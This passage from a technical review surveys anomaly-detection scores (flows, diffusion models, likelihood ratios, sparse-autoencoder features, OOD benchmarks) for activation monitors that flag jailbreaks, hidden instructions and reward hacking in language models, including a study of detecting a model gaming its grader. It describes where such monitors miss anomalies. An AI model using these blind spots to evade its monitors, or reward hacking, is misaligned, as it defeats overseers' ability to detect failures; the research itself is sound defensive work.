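A goodness-of-fit test can catch this point because it checks how the flow's outputs are distributed, not just their total length. If the flow fits well, the 4,096 outputs for a normal activation should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. With this many values, a gap above about 0.025 should occur only 1% of the time, and the strange point has a gap of about 0.5. But one output at 10 standard deviations among 4,095 ordinary ones changes the gap by at most 1/4,096, so the test is no better than Mahalanobis distance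 at detecting an anomaly confined to a few outputs.

In *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) apply this kind of test to sequences of measurements. Their flow takes recent measurements into account, and they train it so that its outputs for normal data follow a simple pattern over time. They then test whether the outputs in a window follow that pattern. This can detect anomalies even where the density is high. The method would suit a monitor that records every token of an answer, although it tests whole windows rather than single points.

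The test's theoretical threshold is valid only if the flow turns normal data into the expected distribution. Baumgartner and colleagues check this by running the same test on the training data before using the detector. A large flow may fail this check. Developers can then still use the size of the gap as a score and take the threshold from a calibration set.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes two related scores for recordings of brain activity. One checks whether the noise obtained by running a flow-matching model backwards looks like the Gaussian noise used in training. The other measures how typical each of three quantities is: the total log density, the log density of the output, and the volume term. An unusually high volume term can raise an alarm even if the total looks normal.

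### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that low density could not define an anomaly even if a developer knew the exact density of normal data, because density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a measurement *x* between 0 and 1 has density 2*x*. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record *z* = *x*⁴ instead, we lose no information, since we can recover *x* from *z*. But the change-of-variables formula gives a density of 50 for the first point and 0.62 for the second, so now 0.9 looks more anomalous. If we record *x*² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and neither point looks more anomalous than the other.

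Le Lan and Dinh show that, in any number of dimensions, an invertible function can turn almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one, where density scores and typicality tests both fail completely. Another invertible function can give selected points any densities. They argue that whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so a density score must rely on an unstated assumption that they are meaningful.

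Rotating or linearly rescaling the activations changes all densities by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But the layers of a language model are not linear, so two layers could contain exactly the same information about an input and still produce different density rankings. The choice of layer therefore affects which activations count as improbable.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument is limited by its assumption that normal data have some positive density everywhere. If a kind of activation never occurs in normal use, its true density is zero in any coordinates. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) think this is usual for images, and argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that pictures of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs probably do not overlap at all. A fitted model will still give the empty regions some density, though, and training does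 little to control how much. In a language model, an attack written in ordinary words may well produce activations that also occur in normal use.

### Likelihood ratios

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If *p* is the density of normal activations and *q* is the density under a background model, a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in *p*/*q*. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a simple example of this approach. What counts as an anomaly then depends on the background model, but developers can state and test that choice.

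*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trained one image model on pictures of clothing and a background model on randomly altered copies of them. The first model's density mostly measured how much of a picture was empty, and its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.091. Both models had learned the empty areas, so dividing the first model's density by the background model's removed the influence of those areas and raised the AUROC to 0.996.

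That success depended on a good background model. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background's log density widens the average gap between normal data and outliers if the background model gives outliers higher densities than normal data, and narrows it if the model gives them lower ones. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds that both models must capture the irrelevant variation equally well, which takes extra training and tuning.

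A language model monitor could score an activation by the ratio of its density under a model fitted to normal conversations to its density under a background model fitted to general web text. This would reduce the influence of patterns common to all text. But the ratio might miss an attack that is rare in both datasets, even though it would make an attack stand out if it appeared often in the web text and never in the normal conversations.

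### Counting local dimensions

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how a region can have high density but low probability. Suppose a model has learned two clusters in three dimensions. Normal data form a flat sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. Outliers form a thin line, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if the model assigns the line only 0.1% of the probability, the density at the line's centre is 10 times that at the sheet's centre, because the line's probability is concentrated in a much smaller volume.

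The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. It is two on a sheet and one on a line. Simple pictures tend to vary in fewer ways than complex ones. This would explain why a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gives high densities to pictures of house numbers, while the reverse does not happen.

The proposed detector raises an alarm if the density is low, or if the density is high but the local dimension is unusually small. For a flow, it estimates the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change in the output noticeably changes the corresponding input. The table gives AUROCs for this detector and other scores on the same trained models, with the training data named first in each column. Complexity correction adjusts the density for how well an image compressor shrinks the image.

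| Score | Clothing / digits | Animals and vehicles / house numbers | Animals and vehicles / faces | House numbers / animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: density | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow: density and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: density | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
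| Diffusion: reconstruction error | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 |
| Diffusion: density and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio did much worse here on clothing and digits than in the 2019 test. Both it and the complexity correction also worsened the results in the last column, where plain density already worked. Many tests leave out such cases, so a correction can look better than it is. An operator who doesn't know what the next anomaly will look like needs a score that works in both directions.

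Combining density and dimension did so, although faces remained hard to detect. The AUROCs may be optimistic because the method has two thresholds, and the calculation uses the best pair for each false positive rate. An operator could not identify that pair without examples of the anomalies. The results also come only from images. With 4,096-dimensional activations, estimating the dimension would mean analysing a matrix with 16.8 million entries for every input.

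### Combining readouts from a diffusion model

A diffusion model provides several scores, which can give conflicting results. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) compared three scores from a single model trained on animals and vehicles: the density, the steepness of the learned energy function, and the distance an image moved when it followed the slope downhill. Steepness had an average AUROC of 0.763 on house numbers and textures, while the distance moved had AUROCs of 0.218 and 0.301. In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, a similar measure of steepness had an AUROC of 0.722 for a flow trained on animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, but 0.200 when they swapped the datasets.

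Errors in the predicted velocity can work well. The score in *Flow Mismatching* (2026) detected anomalous images with an AUROC of 0.917 after 100 passes through the training data and 0.987 after 2,000. But Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that denoising error can rank outliers as more normal than normal data even when the network is ideal. They split the difference in average error between outliers and normal data into two parts:

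- how much harder outliers are to denoise than normal data, when each has its own ideal denoiser
- the extra error from using the normal data's denoiser on the outliers

The second part is never negative, so it always helps detection. The first part can be negative if the outliers are simple, and when it outweighs the second, outliers get lower errors than normal inputs.

*DUO* therefore adds a second score, sensitivity, which measures how strongly the features inside the diffusion network respond to small random changes in a noisy input. Two inputs that the network denoises equally well can still differ in sensitivity. The final score is a weighted sum of the denoising error and the sensitivity, both standardised on normal data.

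The combination raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method and ran more than 30 times faster. Javid and colleagues tuned it without real outliers. They chose to measure the layer of the diffusion network that best distinguished normal images from rotated and flipped copies. Activations have no obvious equivalent of a rotated picture, so a version for language models would need another source of artificial anomalies, such as activations from text with its sentences shuffled. The layer that best detected shuffled text might not be the best one for detecting a jailbreak.

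## Scoring with sparse dictionary features

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density depends on the choice of coordinates, which is a reason to look for meaningful ones. The dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are meant to be such coordinates. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a request for a password. A monitor can use the list of active features, their strengths and the part of the activation they don't explain.

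### From an activation to a list of features

The encoder turns an activation *a* into a vector of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximate activation *a*′:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_E *a* + *b*_E)

*a*′ = *W*_D *z* + *b*_D

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of *W*_D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. The difference *a* − *a*′ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise

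‖*a* − *a*′‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises active features, so a larger λ usually leaves fewer features active. Another common design, the top-*k* SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the safe examples in their reference pool. For Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, an average of 66 features were active on each input.

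### Why a Gaussian is the wrong shape

With 66 active features out of 16,384, a typical feature is zero more than 99% of the time. Suppose a feature is active on a share *q* of normal inputs, always with strength *v*. Its mean is *qv* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*)*v*². When it is active, it adds (1 − *q*)/*q* to the squared Mahalanobis distance, regardless of *v*.

When a feature that is active on 1% of normal inputs fires, it adds 99 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. One that is active on 1 in 10,000 adds 9,999. A Gaussian's −log *p* includes half the squared distance, so the two features add about 50 and 5,000 to it. They should add only 4.6 and 9.2, which is −log *q* for a feature active on a fraction *q* of normal inputs. The Gaussian therefore treats a rare but harmless feature as an almost impossible event.

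A better model gives each feature a probability *q* of being active and a distribution over its strength when it is active. An active feature contributes −log *q* to the score, plus a term for its strength, and an inactive one contributes −log(1 − *q*).

Chen and colleagues divided their reference set into clusters and compared two ways of measuring distance from the nearest cluster's average features. On Qwen3 8B, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.770, while the sum of absolute differences had 0.915. On Gemma 4 26B, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, at 0.785 against 0.762. Chen and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis distance's poor results elsewhere to having too few examples per cluster to estimate a covariance, so the shape of the data may be only part of the problem.

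### Five scores on a small example

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a dictionary of five features and a reference set of 1,000 conversations. Active features always have a strength of 1, and the squared reconstruction error is usually about 1.

| Feature | Active in the reference set |
|---|---|
| 1. Question about an account | 50% |
| 2. Request to reset a password | the other 50% |
| 3. Polite wording | 50% |
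| 4. Spelling mistakes | 10% |
| 5. Computer code | never |

Three unusual messages are polite questions about an account. X also contains computer code, Y also asks about a password reset, and Z also contains a hidden instruction, for which the dictionary has no feature.

| Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Features never seen in the reference set | 1 | 0 | 0 |
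| Squared distance, features treated as independent | undefined | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Known features never seen together | 0 pairs | 1 pair | 0 pairs |
| Number of active features | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Only X has a feature, feature 5, that never appears in the reference set. Feature 5 therefore has zero variance, and the distance for X is undefined unless the developer sets a minimum variance. Firing rates work better here. If the developer adds two imaginary cases to the data for each feature, one where it is active and one where it is inactive, feature 5 gets a rate of 1/1,002 and adds 6.9 to the score.

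The distance misses Y and Z, and it would give an ordinary message with spelling mistakes a score of 12. It is better at detecting a familiar feature with an unfamiliar strength. If feature 1 had a strength of 5, it would add 81 to the score.

Y stands out only in the co-occurrence score. If features 1 and 2 were independent, they would appear together in about 250 of the 1,000 conversations, but they never do. Z stands out only in the reconstruction error. Counting active features catches none of the three, since normal messages have between one and three active features, but it would catch a message that activated all five.

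### Never-seen features and the size of the reference set

Johnston and colleagues tested the never-seen count and the independent distance on their quirky models. Their SAEs came from the models before the fine-tuning that taught the faulty rules. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, on the same project, reports that on Llama 3.1 8B both scores performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

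The never-seen count is very sensitive to the amount of reference data. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) recorded which features appeared in a sample of English web text, then checked how often other features appeared in new English text.

| Model | Reference tokens | New inputs with an unseen feature | Dictionary features still unseen |
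|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 32.9% | 455 of 24,576 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 1.2% | 177 of 24,576 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 10.0% | 532 of 16,384 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 0.4% | 383 of 16,384 |

With the small reference set, a monitor for GPT-2 would raise an alarm on a third of ordinary English. The larger set nearly eliminates these false alarms, but leaves only about 1% of GPT-2's features able to trigger an alarm. A chatbot with a narrow purpose would leave more features unused, so more could trigger an alarm. For a general-purpose chatbot, firing rates are the better choice, because a feature that appeared once in 200,000 tokens still counts as rare.

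### Counting active features

The number of active features is the simplest of these scores. *AutoIDS* (2019) used an early version. It trained a sparse autoencoder on normal computer-network traffic and flagged traffic whose code was not sparse enough.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggested using the number of features active on the current input as a runtime signal for language models. Their main subject was the Sparse Semantic Dimension, a measure of complexity they used to derive limits on how badly a model can perform on new text. The measure is *P* log(*em*/*P*) for a dataset that uses *P* of the *m* features in the dictionary. Calculating it takes a whole dataset, so they suggested the count as a substitute. They expected the count to jump on unfamiliar inputs, because a few features would not describe them well.

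The test used existing sparse autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma-2B, with 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens from English web text, code and randomly chosen tokens.

| Input | GPT-2 Small: mean | Maximum | Gemma-2B: mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 165 | 60.3 | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 | 203 | 64.3 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 419 | 78.3 | 3,840 |

Random tokens shifted GPT-2's whole distribution of feature counts upwards. Gemma's average rose less, but a few of its counts were very large. Code had a much smaller effect on both models. Gemma's reported mean rose slightly on code, although Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal describe the counts as shifting towards fewer features. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, their means and standard deviations imply an AUROC for detecting code of about 0.62 on GPT-2 and 0.56 on Gemma.

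They suggest raising an alarm when more than 500 features are active. This rule would cause no false alarms on their English text, but it would never detect random tokens on GPT-2, where the highest count was 419. On Gemma, the counts for random tokens had a mean of 78.3 and a standard deviation of 93.7. Whatever the distribution, at most 5% of counts with that mean and standard deviation can exceed 500, so the rule would miss at least 95% of the random tokens.

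A fixed number is also unlikely to carry over to another dictionary. Chen and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 4 26B with different penalties and training lengths, and the average count ranged from 31 to 103. With a top-*k* SAE the count is useless because it can never exceed *k*.

The count doesn't record which features are active, and another of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiments shows how much that matters to the model's predictions. They kept the number of active features and their strengths but shuffled which features those strengths belonged to, then put the decoded result back into the model. The typical change in the model's prediction loss rose from near zero to about 6.5 bits on GPT-2 and 8.5 bits on Gemma.

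### Familiar features at unusual strengths

Chen and colleagues' simplest detector keeps only the features that are active most often across the reference set, between 25 and 400 depending on the model, and discards the rest, including any that are new. It then groups the reference inputs into 50 to 200 clusters. A new input's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its values for the kept features and the nearest cluster's averages.

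Discarding the rarer features raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. It changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on the other four models. But the best number of features to keep varied widely between models. With 100 clusters, keeping 200 features instead of 50 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.915 on Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 0.875 to 0.748 on GPT-oss. Chen and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples.

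The detector works because unsafe inputs mostly activate the same common features as safe ones, but with different strengths. Within a typical cluster, 94% to 100% of the features common in either group were common in both, depending on the model. This comparison covered only features that the detector had kept and that were active on more than half of the inputs in a group, so it would miss any rare features that unsafe inputs may also activate.

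Image classifiers behave similarly. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, looked at photographs of plants that a classifier had mistaken for plant pots. These photographs activated the main plant-pot features, but more weakly and more evenly than real plant pots did. The researchers convert the strengths of a class's main features into proportions *P*ᵢ and compare them with the average proportions *Q*ᵢ for that class:

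score = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ)

This score measures whether the pattern is too even but ignores overall strength, so an image that activated every main feature at exactly half its usual strength would score zero.

### When the dictionary has no feature for the anomaly

An SAE learns features for things that recur in its training data. If all of that data is normal, the dictionary may have no feature for the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. This is a serious objection to the never-seen count in particular, because a feature must be in the dictionary to become active.

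The anomaly may still be detectable. If it adds an unfamiliar direction *u* to the activation, the encoder's values before the ReLU change by *W*_E *u*. This can strengthen some known features and weaken others. Anything the decoder cannot reproduce becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained their dictionaries only on safe data, yet the distance score had an average AUROC of 0.904 on the five larger models. A second detector, which scores reconstruction error using a separate selection of features for each cluster, averaged 0.909. However, the safe data included the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks and the harmless examples from the other two test collections. The dictionaries were therefore trained on material close to the unsafe examples, so the results provide little evidence about completely new behaviour.

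Reconstruction error doesn't require a sparse dictionary either. *MaRS* calculated it with a small network that compresses activations, and a developer who wants only this score might find such a network simpler to train.

Another reply is to train the dictionary on unlabelled traffic that may contain anomalies, then use trusted examples to learn which features are normal. A feature that is active in the traffic but never in the trusted examples is worth investigating. This suits a developer who can collect conversations first and review them later. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only about 20 times in a pool of 206,000. Learning a feature for it would barely reduce the training loss, so the SAE may not learn one. Harmless new topics would also produce new features, and people would have to read examples to distinguish these from features that indicate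 failures.

A third option is to look for unusual combinations of known features. The fraudster who asks a writing assistant for an email to bank customers may activate only features for email, banking and politeness, which are each normal but might be unusual in combination.

Combinations of features are difficult to score because there are so many. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and an input with 100 active features contains 4,950 of them. If two unrelated features are each active on 0.1% of inputs, they should appear together about 0.2 times in 206,000 examples, so never having seen them together is not evidence of an anomaly. Pair counts are informative only for fairly common features. If bank employees request the same email, the combination is normal too.

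### Naming the features behind an alarm

A Mahalanobis distance gives a reviewer one number. With a score built from dictionary features, the reviewer can also see which features contributed most. For example, they might see that a conversation about gardening activated features for malware. This could help them dismiss a false alarm quickly or spot a failure that isn't apparent from the text alone.

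In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to detect anomalous inputs to image classifiers. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, averaged over several layers. A low score indicates an anomaly. To name a feature, they gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and asked what the images had in common.

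The names fitted normal images better than anomalous ones. A poor fit is a useful sign that something is wrong, but it also means the explanations are least accurate when the alarm is correct. Oh and colleagues' photographs of plants would have produced an alarm that named plant-pot features. A reviewer should treat the names as leads to check against the conversation.

Using features also loses information. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced activations with their reconstructions, the prediction loss on English text changed by an average of 0.22 bits on GPT-2 and 0.50 bits on Gemma, so the missing part affected the models' predictions. A monitor that scores only the features cannot detect an anomaly in that part. Scoring the reconstruction error as well solves this, because the decoded features and the error vector add up to the original activation. But the error vector has no named components,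 so an alarm from it is no easier to explain than one from a Mahalanobis distance.

A monitor should measure reconstruction error by comparing the activation with its reconstruction directly, rather than by measuring how much the reconstruction changes the model's loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that replacing activations with their reconstructions changed the loss on random tokens by only 0.06 bits for GPT-2 and 0.14 bits for Gemma, less than on English. The models' predictions on random tokens were already poor, so a bad reconstruction could hardly make them worse. Comparing directly also avoids running the rest of the model twice.

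### Training on labelled reward hacking

Supervised detectors can also use sparse dictionary features. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) used them to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

One reward-hacking monitor uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on activations from two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B. One version was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking, so that the SAEs could learn features for the misbehaviour. A linear classifier, trained on the main directions of variation in these features, estimates whether each token came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these estimates over the tokens and the last four layers, and raises an alarm if the result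 is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on further versions of the models, fine-tuned on data containing between 5% and 90% reward hacking. They used the F1 score to compare its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

| Reward hacking in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
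| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

The monitor was not trained on any of these versions, but they had all been trained on the same collection of hacks as the version used to train it. The results therefore show that the monitor can detect a known type of misbehaviour in a new model, but not that it can detect a new type. The training labels also recorded which version produced each token, not whether the token was part of a hack, so the classifier may have partly learned other differences between the two sets of fine-tuning data.

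## What out-of-distribution benchmarks show

Most of the evidence about anomaly scores comes from image classifiers, where researchers have compared dozens of scores under the same conditions. How well a score did in these comparisons depended heavily on the network and on what counted as an anomaly.

### Near and far shifts

In an OOD benchmark, researchers run an image classifier on new images from the collection it was trained on and on images from other collections with different categories. They then measure how well each OOD score separates the two groups, usually by AUROC.

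Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *OpenOOD*, a shared benchmark, because some researchers reported results only on data that suited their methods, and details such as image preprocessing differed between papers. Its outliers are either near shifts, which change only the categories of the images, or far shifts, which also change their style or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are a near shift, and handwritten digits or textures are a far shift.

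In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark to 40 methods. They removed outlier images that actually showed normal categories, and tuned the methods on outlier categories that did not appear in the test. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied to separate near outliers from far ones clearly by meaning, so they called an ImageNet outlier set near if detectors did badly on it, which makes near shifts on ImageNet hard by definition.

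The table gives AUROCs for five of the scores. ASH prunes and rescales the activations before the classifier computes its outputs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
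| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the five on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on ImageNet's near shifts, although these results predate the unit-length scaling of Mahalanobis++. ASH also did much worse on vision transformers than on the ResNet-50 used for the ImageNet columns, while the relative Mahalanobis score suited transformers better.

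Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test that counted blurred or noisy photographs and pictures in other styles as normal if they showed normal categories. On ImageNet's near shifts, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For the highest class probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The false alarms on Swahili conversations are the same problem in a language model.

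The benchmark leaves out generative methods, so it provides little evidence about normalizing flows or diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues explain that generative methods had not yet been shown to work on data as large as ImageNet and were generally less competitive.

### What predicts the best score

If no score works best everywhere, it would help to know in advance which one suits a given network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer, each with four image collections as training data.

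The study sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance, as measured by CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text. For each setting, it looked for the scores that were statistically tied for best. Its measure, AUGRC, tracks the errors that remain as a system rejects more of its most suspicious inputs.

| Shift | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
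| Near | Scores from the classifier's raw outputs | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Mostly scores based on class centres and decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Scores based on class centres, decision boundaries and neighbours | Mainly the part of the activation outside the main directions |

Scores based on class probabilities were best at a different task, detecting normal images that the classifier had mislabelled. Scaling to unit length improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer, but the scaled score was rarely in the best group. It did much better on ImageNet models, where it was the single best score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the unscaled version.

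On the convolutional network, dropping low-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to put it in the best group. This complicates the earlier advice to keep those directions, because dropping them hurt in Rippel and colleagues' test on product photographs but usually helped here.

Neural collapse predicted the rankings best. As a classifier trains, the activations for each class tend to gather around a single point, and the class centres tend to spread out evenly and line up with the classifier's weights. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of the degree of collapse in each network. Networks with similar measurements had similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. Scores based on class centres and boundaries did better when collapse was strong, and scores based on gradients or reconstruction did better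 when it was weak.

They then trained a predictor on the first convolutional network's results and used it, without any outliers, to pick a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 scores for another network, ResNet-18. The table shows how many AUGRC points the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22.

| Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best fixed score |
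|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predictor's shortlist of eight scores cut the shortfall of the best fixed score by 55% to 80%, but much of that reduction came from having eight attempts instead of one. A developer would still need some way to choose from the shortlist. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one, so the method works only between closely related networks.

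### Comparisons on text

Most text benchmarks use a language model to turn each text into a single vector, called an embedding, and then look for unusual vectors. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) compared 19 algorithms on eight datasets and found that applying a standard detector to embeddings beat networks trained for the whole task at once. No single method did best on all eight datasets, as *TAD-Bench* (2025) notes. *Text-ADBench* (2025) found such results regular enough that past measurements can be used to predict how well a method will do on a new dataset.

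These datasets mostly come from classification tasks, so an anomaly is usually a text with a different label, such as spam or fake news. Scores that work on them can fail on safety data. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied nearest-neighbour distance to text embeddings and got AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on toxic text, but at a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate was mostly above 80%. In six other tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 and was below chance in four.

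A score that uses no activations sometimes does better than one that does. In Hofmann and colleagues' test on general language modelling, the model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, about 0.1 higher than the Mahalanobis score and nearest-neighbour distance. At a 5% false positive rate, perplexity caught 40.8% of the outliers, nearly as many as AP-OOD. Developers should therefore include perplexity in any comparison, since the model already computes token probabilities.

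### Whether distance answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot fix these problems. Their argument starts from the features a network learns. A classifier trained to tell cats from trucks needs features that separate those two classes, but its training doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs.

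An unfamiliar input can produce normal-looking activations. In one experiment, a small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. When activations overlap this much, no score computed from them can reliably separate the inputs.

Li and colleagues estimated how common such overlap is in larger networks by training a linear classifier on the activations of both normal images and outliers. They counted the examples it could not separate as unavoidable error. This is only a rough limit, because a nonlinear classifier might do better and they used only the last layer before the output.

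Even when the activations differ, they may differ in only a few directions, and which ones depends on the outliers. A distance fitted to normal data therefore cannot give those directions extra weight. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score on four ImageNet models to between 32 and 256 principal directions, using the outliers to find the directions and choose how many to keep. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one model, the directions that worked best for unfamiliar objects made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

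They conclude that a distance score measures whether activations are far from those seen in training, not whether the input came from a different distribution. Confidence scores have a similar flaw, because they measure how uncertain the classifier is about which label to assign. An ordinary photograph containing several objects has several reasonable labels, so it can also get a low confidence score. In their tests, confidence scores separated such photographs from real outliers with AUROCs of only about 0.6.

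The same thing happened with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reached 96.3% accuracy on normal data. At a 5% false positive rate, where random scores would flag 5% of examples, its confidence scores flagged 12% to 17% of examples adapted from questions about Wikipedia and 4% to 5% of examples drawn from image captions.

Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies.

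- Scaling helped, but slowly. At a 5% false positive rate, the highest class probability caught 17% of unfamiliar objects with a ResNet-18 and 44% with a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with the large model, the estimated unavoidable error was above 5%, and the best of six scores was still well below the linear classifier trained on outliers.
- Hybrid scores, which combine distance with confidence, improved the detection of textures for some models. They had no clear advantage on wildlife or unfamiliar objects.
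- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of example outliers. It improved detection on most of the test sets but not on handwritten digits, which looked little like the examples. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of normal images by more than 10%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for outliers like those in training. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "other" recognised bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

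### The case against generative models

A separate objection, from Li and colleagues, is that even a perfect density model may rank inputs badly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input *x* is an outlier depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | outlier)/*p*(*x*), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

In their one-dimensional example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A correct model of the normal data, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. If we move the model's centre far to the left, it fits the normal data badly, but its outlier score rises with *x* and the AUROC improves to 0.921. This improvement depends on knowing which side the outliers are on. If they were centred on −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.079 and the correct model's would still be 0.855. So the example is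 a better argument for using information about likely failures than for using a bad density model without that information.

Experiments show the same tension between fitting normal data and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's activations, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. This steadily worsened the fit to normal data but improved the detection of unfamiliar objects. With normalizing flows trained on faces, improving the fit beyond a certain point reduced the AUROC for detecting other photographs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected wildlife reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having seen any in training. This resembles the earlier failures in which flows gave outliers higher densities than normal images.

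Density also depends on how finely the normal data divide into types. Suppose half the images in a collection show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within their species. A model that learns the breeds will rate every dog as 100 times less probable than every cat. A chatbot monitor could likewise give high anomaly scores to ordinary conversations on subjects with many small variations.

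### Judging a monitor by the failures it catches

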